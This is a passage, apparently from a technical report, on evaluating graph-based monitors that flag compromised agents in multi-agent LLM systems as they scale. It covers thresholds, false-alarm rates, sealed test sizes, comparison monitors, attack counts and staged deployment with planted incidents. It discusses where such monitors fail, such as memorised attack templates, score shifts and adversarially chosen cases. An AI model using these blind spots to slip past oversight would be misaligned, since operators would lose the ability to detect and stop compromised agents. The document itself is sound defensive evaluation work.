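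With eighty agents and $q$ at 10%, a single suspicious agent needs a p-value of at most 0.00125 to be flagged, which is possible only with at least 799 calibration scores. If three agents are equally suspicious, each needs a p-value of at most 0.00375, which requires at least 266 scores. The cut-off becomes less strict as more agents look suspicious, so the operator doesn't need to know the number of attackers in advance.

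*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-values of different agents are related because they all use the same calibration scores. Bates and colleagues prove that the false-discovery guarantee still holds despite this relationship, but they assume that the new cases are otherwise independent. Agents that read one another's messages are not independent, so an operator can't assume the guarantee applies to them.

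Changing the number of agents can break exchangeability more directly. On a fixed graph, a GNN's scores don't depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses this to show that the guarantee holds if the calibration nodes are a random sample of the nodes outside the training set. But when new nodes join, their messages change the vectors of existing nodes, so calibration scores computed before they joined no longer match scores computed afterward.

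Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2024), in *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, fix this by rescoring the calibration nodes in the current graph, so the threshold changes as the graph grows. They tested the method on sets of possible labels that should include the right one 90% of the time. On seven datasets, sets built with the old calibration scores missed this target by 2.7 to 6.4 percentage points on average, while those built with the updated scores missed it by at most 1.3.

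The fix assumes that any node was equally likely to join at any time. Graphs that meet this condition are either dense or empty, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also provide a version for sparse graphs, which gives less weight to calibration nodes with many neighbours. Neither version covers the case where an operator starts with eight programming agents and adds 72 that do other work.

To use the method on a monitor, the operator would need some agents in the large system that are known to be honest. An attack that influenced these agents could still raise their scores, and therefore the threshold. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases that an adversary chooses. Because the guarantee is an average over all agents, a monitor could meet a 1% false-alarm target on eighty agents while falsely flagging the one hub 80% of the time. *GridAnchor* calibrates six types of claim separately, and an operator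 could do the same for hubs, planners and other roles, given enough harmless scores for each.

### Correcting false alarms without labels

Pan and colleagues change the monitor's inputs instead of moving the threshold. Their method, TUNE, adds a small correction to each node's features, leaves the trained detector unchanged, and needs no labels from the new graph. It computes each node's vector once with messages from neighbours and once without them, using an extra step to estimate what familiar neighbours would have contributed. A large gap between the two vectors suggests that unfamiliar neighbours are distorting the result, so TUNE adjusts the correction to shrink the gap.

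Pan and colleagues tested this by leaving one group of normal nodes out of training and including it in the test. TUNE raised the average AUROC of all three detectors on all eight datasets. For one detector, BWGNN, AUROC rose by about 0.02 to 0.13. On a dataset of online questions, it rose from 0.50 to 0.63, which is still weak.

The results measure ranking, not false alarms at a fixed threshold, so an operator would have to recalibrate the threshold after the correction. Making unfamiliar nodes look more normal could also hide a new kind of attack, since that would be unfamiliar too. The improved rankings suggest that TUNE didn't hide most anomalies in these datasets, but none of the datasets involved an attacker trying to exploit the correction. Nobody seems to have tested TUNE on AI agents.

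### Choosing a rule for raising alarms

An operator has three main options: keep the old threshold, flag a fixed number of agents, or set a new threshold for the larger system. The table compares them for eighty agents, using the bell-curve example with independent errors.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm per round, no attackers | Recall, 3 attackers | Recall, 30 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold, 1% per agent | 55% | 90% | 90% |
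| Always flag three agents | 100% | Up to 100% | At most 10% |
| New threshold, 5% per round | 5% | 65% | 65% |

Keeping the old threshold is reasonable if false alarms cause little trouble or attackers are a large and constant share of the system, as long as the monitor's scores don't shift as the system grows. But keeping it can also weaken protection, as happened when Xiong and colleagues left MAPLE-Guard's thresholds unchanged for larger systems.

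Flagging a fixed number of agents suits a human reviewer who has time to check, say, three a day. It is a poor rule for cutting agents off automatically, although it worked for Miao and colleagues, who knew how many attackers they had planted.

For automatic blocking, the best default is to set the threshold from the maximum scores in attack-free runs of the large system. The formula for $p$ corrects only for the number of agents, while real runs also reflect correlated errors and shifts in the scores. If the number of agents changes during use, the operator needs thresholds for several sizes or a procedure that adjusts to the size, such as the one in *GridAnchor*.

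If a recall of 65% is too low, the operator needs a monitor that separates attackers from honest agents more clearly, or a response that does less harm when an alarm is false. FGLGuard, for example, can give an agent one chance to rewrite a blocked answer before refusing the answer. On Agent-SafetyBench, this raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 72.5% to 77.2%, with almost no change in safety. An operator could request rewrites at a low threshold and cut an agent off only at a higher one.

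## Designing an evaluation that would expose failure at scale

Suppose a vendor has trained a monitor on systems of eight agents and offers it for a system of 200. A reviewer who has done the checks so far knows which failures to expect. To find out whether those failures happen, the reviewer has to run the monitor on large systems and design the runs so that a bad result can be traced to a cause.

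### A ladder of sizes

The reviewer tests the monitor on systems of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 200 agents. The developer may use runs at the first four sizes for anything, including further training. The runs with 128 and 200 agents stay sealed until the developer has frozen the monitor. If the developer then changes the monitor in response to the results, those runs become development data, and the new version must be tested on fresh runs.

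The alarm threshold needs an exception, because the right threshold depends on the number of agents. The reviewer sets it at each size from a separate batch of attack-free runs. Both sides write down the rule for setting it beforehand, such as taking the highest score in 59 runs, so that nobody has a choice to make after seeing the results.

Testing at intermediate system sizes shows where the monitor starts to fail. A monitor that works at 64 agents and fails at 128 may still be worth approving for systems of 64.

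The reviewer should test the monitor at increasing system sizes separately for each of its tasks, because size affects tasks differently. *GraphBench* (2025) tested trained networks on graphs of 128 to 512 nodes. Performance improved with size on two tasks that involve finding sets of links with low total weight, but declined on three others, including finding the largest group of nodes that are all linked to each other. A monitor could likewise keep finding compromised agents in a system of 200 but become unable to identify where a cascade began.

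### Changing one thing at a time

Adding 192 agents to test the monitor at scale also changes other properties of the system, even if it keeps the same kind of connections between agents and the same three attackers. The table shows these changes.

| Wiring | Most neighbours of any agent | Longest distance | Attacker share | Agents that a claim can reach in three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 → 2 | 7 → 199 hops | 37.5% → 1.5% | 88% → 3.5% |
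| Star | 7 → 199 | 2 → 2 hops | 37.5% → 1.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Every agent writes to every other | 7 → 199 | 1 → 1 hop | 37.5% → 1.5% | 100% → 100% |

If the monitor's AUROC fell in the fully connected system, the cause could be the extra senders or the rarer attackers. If it rose, the rarer attackers might have made outliers easier to spot, while the extra senders made detection somewhat harder in a way that didn't show in the average.

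One partial solution is to hold the average number of neighbours constant, as Wittig and colleagues did in one test set by giving random graphs an average of 6.4 links per node. Distances between agents still grow as agents are added. Eight agents with three neighbours each can all be within two hops of one another, but among 200 such agents, some pair must be at least seven hops apart.

Arranging the agents in a ring avoids this problem. In the next table, each agent exchanges messages with its nearest neighbours on the ring, and the attackers are spread evenly. Each row after the second differs from the second in one respect, except the last, which differs in two.

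| What changes | Wiring | Neighbours | Longest distance within a ring | Attackers | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One ring of 8 | 2 | 4 hops | 1 | 4 |
| Number of agents | 25 separate rings of 8 | 2 | 4 hops | 25 | 4 |
| Distance | One ring of 200 | 2 | 100 hops | 25 | 4 |
| Neighbours | One ring of 200, each agent linked to the nearest 25 on either side | 50 | 4 hops | 25 | 4 |
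| Attacker share | 25 separate rings of 8 | 2 | 4 hops | 1 | 4 |
| Rounds | 25 separate rings of 8 | 2 | 4 hops | 25 | 12 |
| Task | 25 separate rings of 8, new tasks | 2 | 4 hops | 25 | 4 |
| Distance and rounds | One ring of 200 | 2 | 100 hops | 25 | 12 |

The second row requires no new runs. Separate rings never exchange messages, so the reviewer can combine 25 recorded eight-agent runs and give them to the monitor as one system. A monitor that uses only local information will give every agent the same score as before, so any change in score comes from a step that uses the whole system. The reviewer can build the row for attacker share the same way, from one run with an attack and 24 without.

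The number of rounds should have its own row because a defence can look useless in a short run. When Xiong and colleagues tested MAPLE-Guard with 50 agents, it lowered the share of outputs damaged by poisoned notes by only 0.7 percentage points after one round, but by 2.5 points after three. A monitor could also get worse in longer runs, as more of the honest agents start repeating the attackers' claims.

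Changing one thing at a time misses failures that occur only when two things change together. In the single ring, a claim can travel at most four hops in four rounds, so the extra distance hardly matters until the runs are longer, which is why the last row is included. The reviewer should then test the system the operator plans to run, with all its changes at once. If the monitor passes every row but fails this test, some combination of changes caused the failure, and the reviewer can undo them one by one to find it.

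### New attacks at the sealed sizes

If the runs with 200 agents reuse attacks from the training data, a monitor can pass by recognising the attacks. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory*, found this problem in a standard test for graph networks. The task is to find a small graph, the pattern, that a program has planted in a larger one. The larger graphs are always new, but the program draws only 100 patterns and uses them in both the training and test data.

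Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi wrote a lookup program that learns only which patterns occur in the training data. It scored 96.6% on the official test, higher than any published network, and 50.6% on new patterns, where guessing gives 50%. Of the five published networks they retrained, the two that did best on the official test lost 8.1 points when the patterns were new but equally large. Those two also came last on new patterns, where a simple regression on link counts beat all five.

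Published tests of agent monitors have the same weakness when every attacker follows one template. A reviewer can measure the effect by running each sealed test twice, once with familiar attacks and once with new ones of similar length in the same graph positions. The difference in results estimates how much the monitor relies on memorized attacks. If it is large, the developer can try using a new attack in every training run. In one of the five networks, using a new pattern in every training and validation graph removed the difference.

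New tasks are easier to create than new attacks. The program Ma and colleagues use to build escape-room puzzles can combine small problems with known answers into about $10^{37}$ different tasks.

### Three comparison monitors

An AUROC of 0.75 at 200 agents could mean either that the monitor has failed to carry over from small systems or that no monitor could do better on these runs. Three comparisons help distinguish the two.

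The first comparison is with a monitor of the same architecture retrained on systems of 200 agents, which estimates the performance attainable at that size. In *Going with the Flow* (2025), networks learned to estimate each group member's influence, using graphs of different sizes. Error was lowest when the training and test sizes matched, and networks trained on 20 nodes did worse on 100-node graphs than those trained on 50 nodes. If the retrained monitor does worse than the original, it probably had too few training runs. Thirty-two runs with 200 agents contain as many labelled agents as 800 runs with eight, but far less variety.

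The next monitor to test reads only text. The fairest version has the same architecture as the original monitor and is trained on the same eight-agent runs, with every link removed. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (2023) explains that a network with links could learn to ignore them, so if the version without links does better, training has led the original monitor to rely on links that mislead it.

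Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that every graph benchmark should include a comparison without the graph. In their experiments on molecules, they replaced the real links with a fixed arrangement unrelated to the molecule, which matched or beat the real links in five of nine cases. They also cut a standard network's error by more than 20% just by enlarging and retuning it, so a vendor who runs the comparison monitors on default settings can make its own product look better than it is.

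The third comparison keeps the trained monitor and shuffles the links it receives. *Quantifying the Alignment of Graph and Features in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a way to do this without changing any node's number of neighbours. For a message graph, the reviewer cuts each arrow into a sending half and a receiving half, shuffles the receiving halves and rejoins the arrows. If the scores are as accurate as before, the monitor doesn't use who wrote to whom. This can happen even in networks built to use a graph. In *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025), removing every link from networks that received background knowledge as a graph hardly changed performance, and the one notable drop was 1.4%. The shuffle is uninformative if all agents write to one another, because every possible arrow already exists.

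The table gives some invented AUROCs at 200 agents and a likely reading of each pattern.

| Monitor | Retrained at 200 | Text only | Shuffled links | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.72 | The monitor carries over and uses the wiring |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 | The wiring is useful at this size, but the monitor learned a rule that holds only in small systems |
| 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | The text does all the work, so the text-only monitor is the safer choice |
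| 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.79 | The real wiring misleads the monitor |
| 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | This architecture can't find the evidence at any training size, or the evidence isn't in the messages |

Retraining or adapting the monitor is worth the money in the second and fourth patterns. In the last pattern, it is worth the money only after the developer gives the monitor more information, such as the times of messages, or a longer reach.

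The same comparison works for monitors that are language models. *EAIR* (2026) had an AI auditor investigate 100 recorded runs with a detailed message graph, with a bare one and with none. For one group of findings, case reviewers supported every finding in all three conditions (37, 35 and 38 respectively), so the graph made no difference to the reliability of those findings.

### What to measure at every size

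Besides AUROC, an operator needs to know the monitor's recall at a fixed system-wide false-alarm rate, such as one false alarm in 20 attack-free runs. Keeping that rate the same makes recall comparable across system sizes.

Time to detection is the number of rounds between an attacker's first malicious message and the first correct alarm. Averaging it over only the caught attacks is misleading, because a monitor that misses all the slow attacks gets a better average. The reviewer should instead report the share of all attacks caught by the end of each round, along with the number of agents compromised by then.

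This measure matters more in a large system, where an attack leaves more victims. Ma and colleagues tested detectors on chains of errors, in which one error leads to others. Recall on the first error in a chain was up to 4 percentage points lower than on the same kinds of error overall, while supervised detectors' recall on errors in the middle of a chain was 12 points higher. If the same is true of attacks, a monitor's average recall could rise at 200 agents because more of the victims are easy to spot, even as the monitor gets worse at finding the source.

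Every figure needs an interval, and the unit for calculating it is the run. Agents in the same run read one another's messages and often work on the same task, so their errors tend to occur together. If $m$ is the number of agents per run and $r$ is the correlation between the errors on any two of them, the number of scores is worth only

$$\frac{\text{number of scores}}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Sixty runs with 200 agents give 12,000 scores. With a correlation of just 0.1, they are worth about 574. If the monitor is right about 90% of agents, the 95% interval is then about 2.5 points either side, not the 0.5 points that a calculation on 12,000 independent scores would give.

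The reviewer can calculate the interval without knowing $r$. A program draws 60 runs at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AUROC. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi resampled whole graphs this way. They also compared methods on the same graphs, which gives narrower intervals for the difference between two monitors because both are tested on the same easy and hard cases. If many runs share one attack template, the program should draw templates instead of runs.

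### How many attacks to stage

Suppose the monitor catches every one of $n$ independent attacks. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Catching 60 out of 60 attacks therefore supports a claim that the monitor misses at most 5% of attacks, while catching 10 out of 10 supports only a claim that it misses at most 26%. The next table gives the number of attacks needed when the monitor misses none, one or two.

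| Miss rate to rule out | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A short test that requires a perfect score will reject many good monitors. A monitor that misses 1% of attacks has only a 55% chance of catching 60 in a row. The same monitor has an 87% chance of missing at most two of 124, a result that supports the same claim about its miss rate. The reviewer has to choose the number of attacks and the permitted misses in advance, because anyone who keeps adding attacks until the result looks good will eventually get a good result.

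An attack here means a whole run, however many agents it compromises. The reviewer has to define a miss, for instance as no correct alarm before the attack has reached five agents. The bound applies only to the mix of attacks in the test. If the 60 attacks include ten of each of six kinds, a monitor that catches all 60 could still miss a quarter of future attacks of any one kind.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires different runs from those used to set the threshold. At 200 agents, the test needs 59 attack-free runs to set the threshold, another 60 to check it, and 60 runs with attacks. These 179 runs take 35,800 calls to a language model per round, between five and six times as many as for G-Safeguard's whole training set. The other sizes and the retrained comparison would add more calls.

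### Cheaper substitutes

Synthetic graphs are quick to generate. GraphUniverse, for example, produces a 1,000-node graph in 1.3 seconds on an ordinary processor. To test whether results on synthetic graphs match those on real data, Van Langendonck and colleagues built synthetic copies of five real datasets and compared how nine kinds of neural network ranked on the copies and the originals. Among networks that use a graph's links, the two rankings were positively correlated for all five datasets. An older generator that produces one average graph per dataset gave negative correlations about half the time.

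These results support using synthetic graphs to choose between architectures, but not to predict a monitor's accuracy, because architectures can be ranked correctly whether their accuracy is high or low. The nodes in these graphs also hold random numbers instead of the texts that agents would have, and no node is trying to avoid detection.

**Simulated agents**, such as scripts or small language models that replace the real ones, restore the text. Flint and colleagues' simulations closely matched live models, but only in a game with one-word answers. For real work, the best evidence comes from tests that changed the model running the agents. When Yu and colleagues switched to a smaller model, the three trained graph monitors they compared all did worse, but their ranking stayed the same on both test sets. The ranking of the three training-free methods reversed on Agent-SafetyBench. In tests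 by Ma and colleagues, the AUROC of some detectors differed by 0.30 or more depending on which model ran the agents.

Cheap agents are useful for debugging a test and finding obvious failures, such as a score that rises with the number of senders. The reviewer should run both cheap and expensive agents in systems of 8 and 16 and measure the difference in their results. If the difference is large or changes between the two sizes, results from cheap agents in a system of 200 have little value.

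**Extending the performance curve** means fitting a formula to the results at small sizes and using it to predict the value at 200. This sometimes works well. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to the training loss of particle-physics models, then trained five more with up to 113 times as much computation as the largest in the fit. All five losses were within 1% of the prediction. However, the curve was based on 136 combinations of model size and computation, and training loss changes unusually smoothly with scale.

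Performance on particular tasks is less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published attempts to predict language models' task performance and found that a straight-line trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely.

A reviewer of a monitor would have only four data points, one for each system size tested. Suppose the miss rate is 4.0% at 8 agents, 5.0% at 16, 6.3% at 32 and 7.8% at 64. Three simple curves fit these figures to within 0.4 percentage points. If the miss rate rises by a fixed amount with every doubling, it reaches about 10% at 200 agents. If it rises by a fixed percentage with every doubling, it reaches 11%, and if it rises by a fixed amount with every added agent, it reaches 17%. With 60 attacks at each size, the standard error is about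 three percentage points, so the reviewer couldn't tell from the data which curve is right. None of the curves would reveal a threshold above 64 agents, such as the size at which a compromise starts to spread faster than it dies out.

Forecasts are still useful if the reviewer writes them down before unsealing the runs with 128 agents. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends this kind of check on sizes left out of the fit, and notes that uncertainty grows with distance beyond the largest size tested. The reviewer can skip the runs with 200 agents if the forecast fails at 128, but has a reason to do them if it succeeds.

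Estimating accuracy without labels is the most tempting substitute, since an operator with a large system already has unlabelled recordings. *GNNEvaluator* (2023) introduced the problem of training a second model to predict a graph neural network's accuracy on an unlabelled graph. *Online GNN Evaluation Under Test-time Graph Distribution Shifts* (2024) extended it to cases where the evaluator no longer has the training data, as is usual for someone who has bought a monitor.

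*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) shows how inaccurate accuracy estimates made without labels can be. The method tested finds the share of predictions that are confident and the share that stay the same when the inputs change slightly, then takes the lower share as the estimated accuracy. It worked fairly well on artificial graphs, but on a graph of Amazon products with noise added to the inputs, it estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true figure was 38%. Bahi calls label-free estimation the central unsolved problem in keeping a graph neural network's confidence in line with its accuracy. With the true labels, a single correction to the confidence scores brought the average gap between confidence and accuracy below 3 percentage points on all five real graphs.

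Even a correct estimate of a monitor's accuracy is little evidence that it catches attackers. If three of 200 agents are attackers, a monitor that calls every agent honest misses all three but is still 98.5% accurate, very confident and perfectly stable. So a high estimate is no reason to approve a monitor, though a low one is a good reason to investigate.

None of the four substitutes can replace the sealed runs. If money is short, the reviewer should drop some intermediate sizes before cutting the number of attacks at 200.

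### Checks during deployment

Passing the sealed tests justifies only starting to expand, since the live system will differ from the test and keep changing. The operator can keep measuring recall by planting harmless test incidents. For example, the operator can instruct one agent to spread a false claim about a fictional customer, and connect any tool that could act on the claim to a dummy account. The people who handle alarms shouldn't know which incidents are tests until they have responded.

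Xiong and colleagues point out that a false note can sit unused in shared memory for several rounds before another agent retrieves it. The operator should therefore keep a list of every planted claim where neither the agents nor the monitor can read it, and use it to delete all copies of those claims when the test ends.

At one planted incident a day, the 60 needed for a 5% bound take two months, and the count starts again if the operator changes the language model. To finish sooner, the operator can plant several on the same day in teams that don't communicate. Like the attacks in the sealed tests, planted incidents measure recall only for the kinds of attack that someone thought to plant.

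Between planted incidents, the operator can track the share of agents whose neighbourhoods resemble the training data. As the system grows, this share will usually fall before anyone notices a missed attack. A sudden fall in one team probably means that its tasks or the connections between its agents have changed, so the operator can plant the next incidents there.

The operator should add agents in stages, at most doubling the system each time, and never go beyond the largest size at which the monitor passed. Going from 8 to 200 agents takes five stages. With one planted incident a day and 60 per stage, that takes about ten months. Before the first stage, the operator should write down what will stop the expansion and give that decision to someone who isn't responsible for delivering the expansion.

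| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The monitor misses one planted incident | Add no agents until someone has found the cause |
| It misses two of 60 | Return to the previous size |
| Seven or more of 60 attack-free runs raise an alarm, when the target is 5% | Add no agents, and set the threshold again |
| The share of familiar neighbourhoods falls below its level in the sealed tests | Add no agents until the monitor has passed tests on the unfamiliar ones |
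| The language model, tools or wiring change | Repeat the tests at the current size before adding agents |
| The monitor misses a real attack | Return to the previous size, and add the attack to the tests |

These limits balance the risk of trusting a poor monitor against the risk of rejecting a good one. A monitor that misses 10% of attacks has a 99% chance of missing at least two of 60 planted incidents, while one that misses 1% has a 12% chance of missing that many and triggering a needless return to the previous size. A monitor that meets the 5% target for false alarms has only about a 3% chance of raising seven or more in 60 runs.
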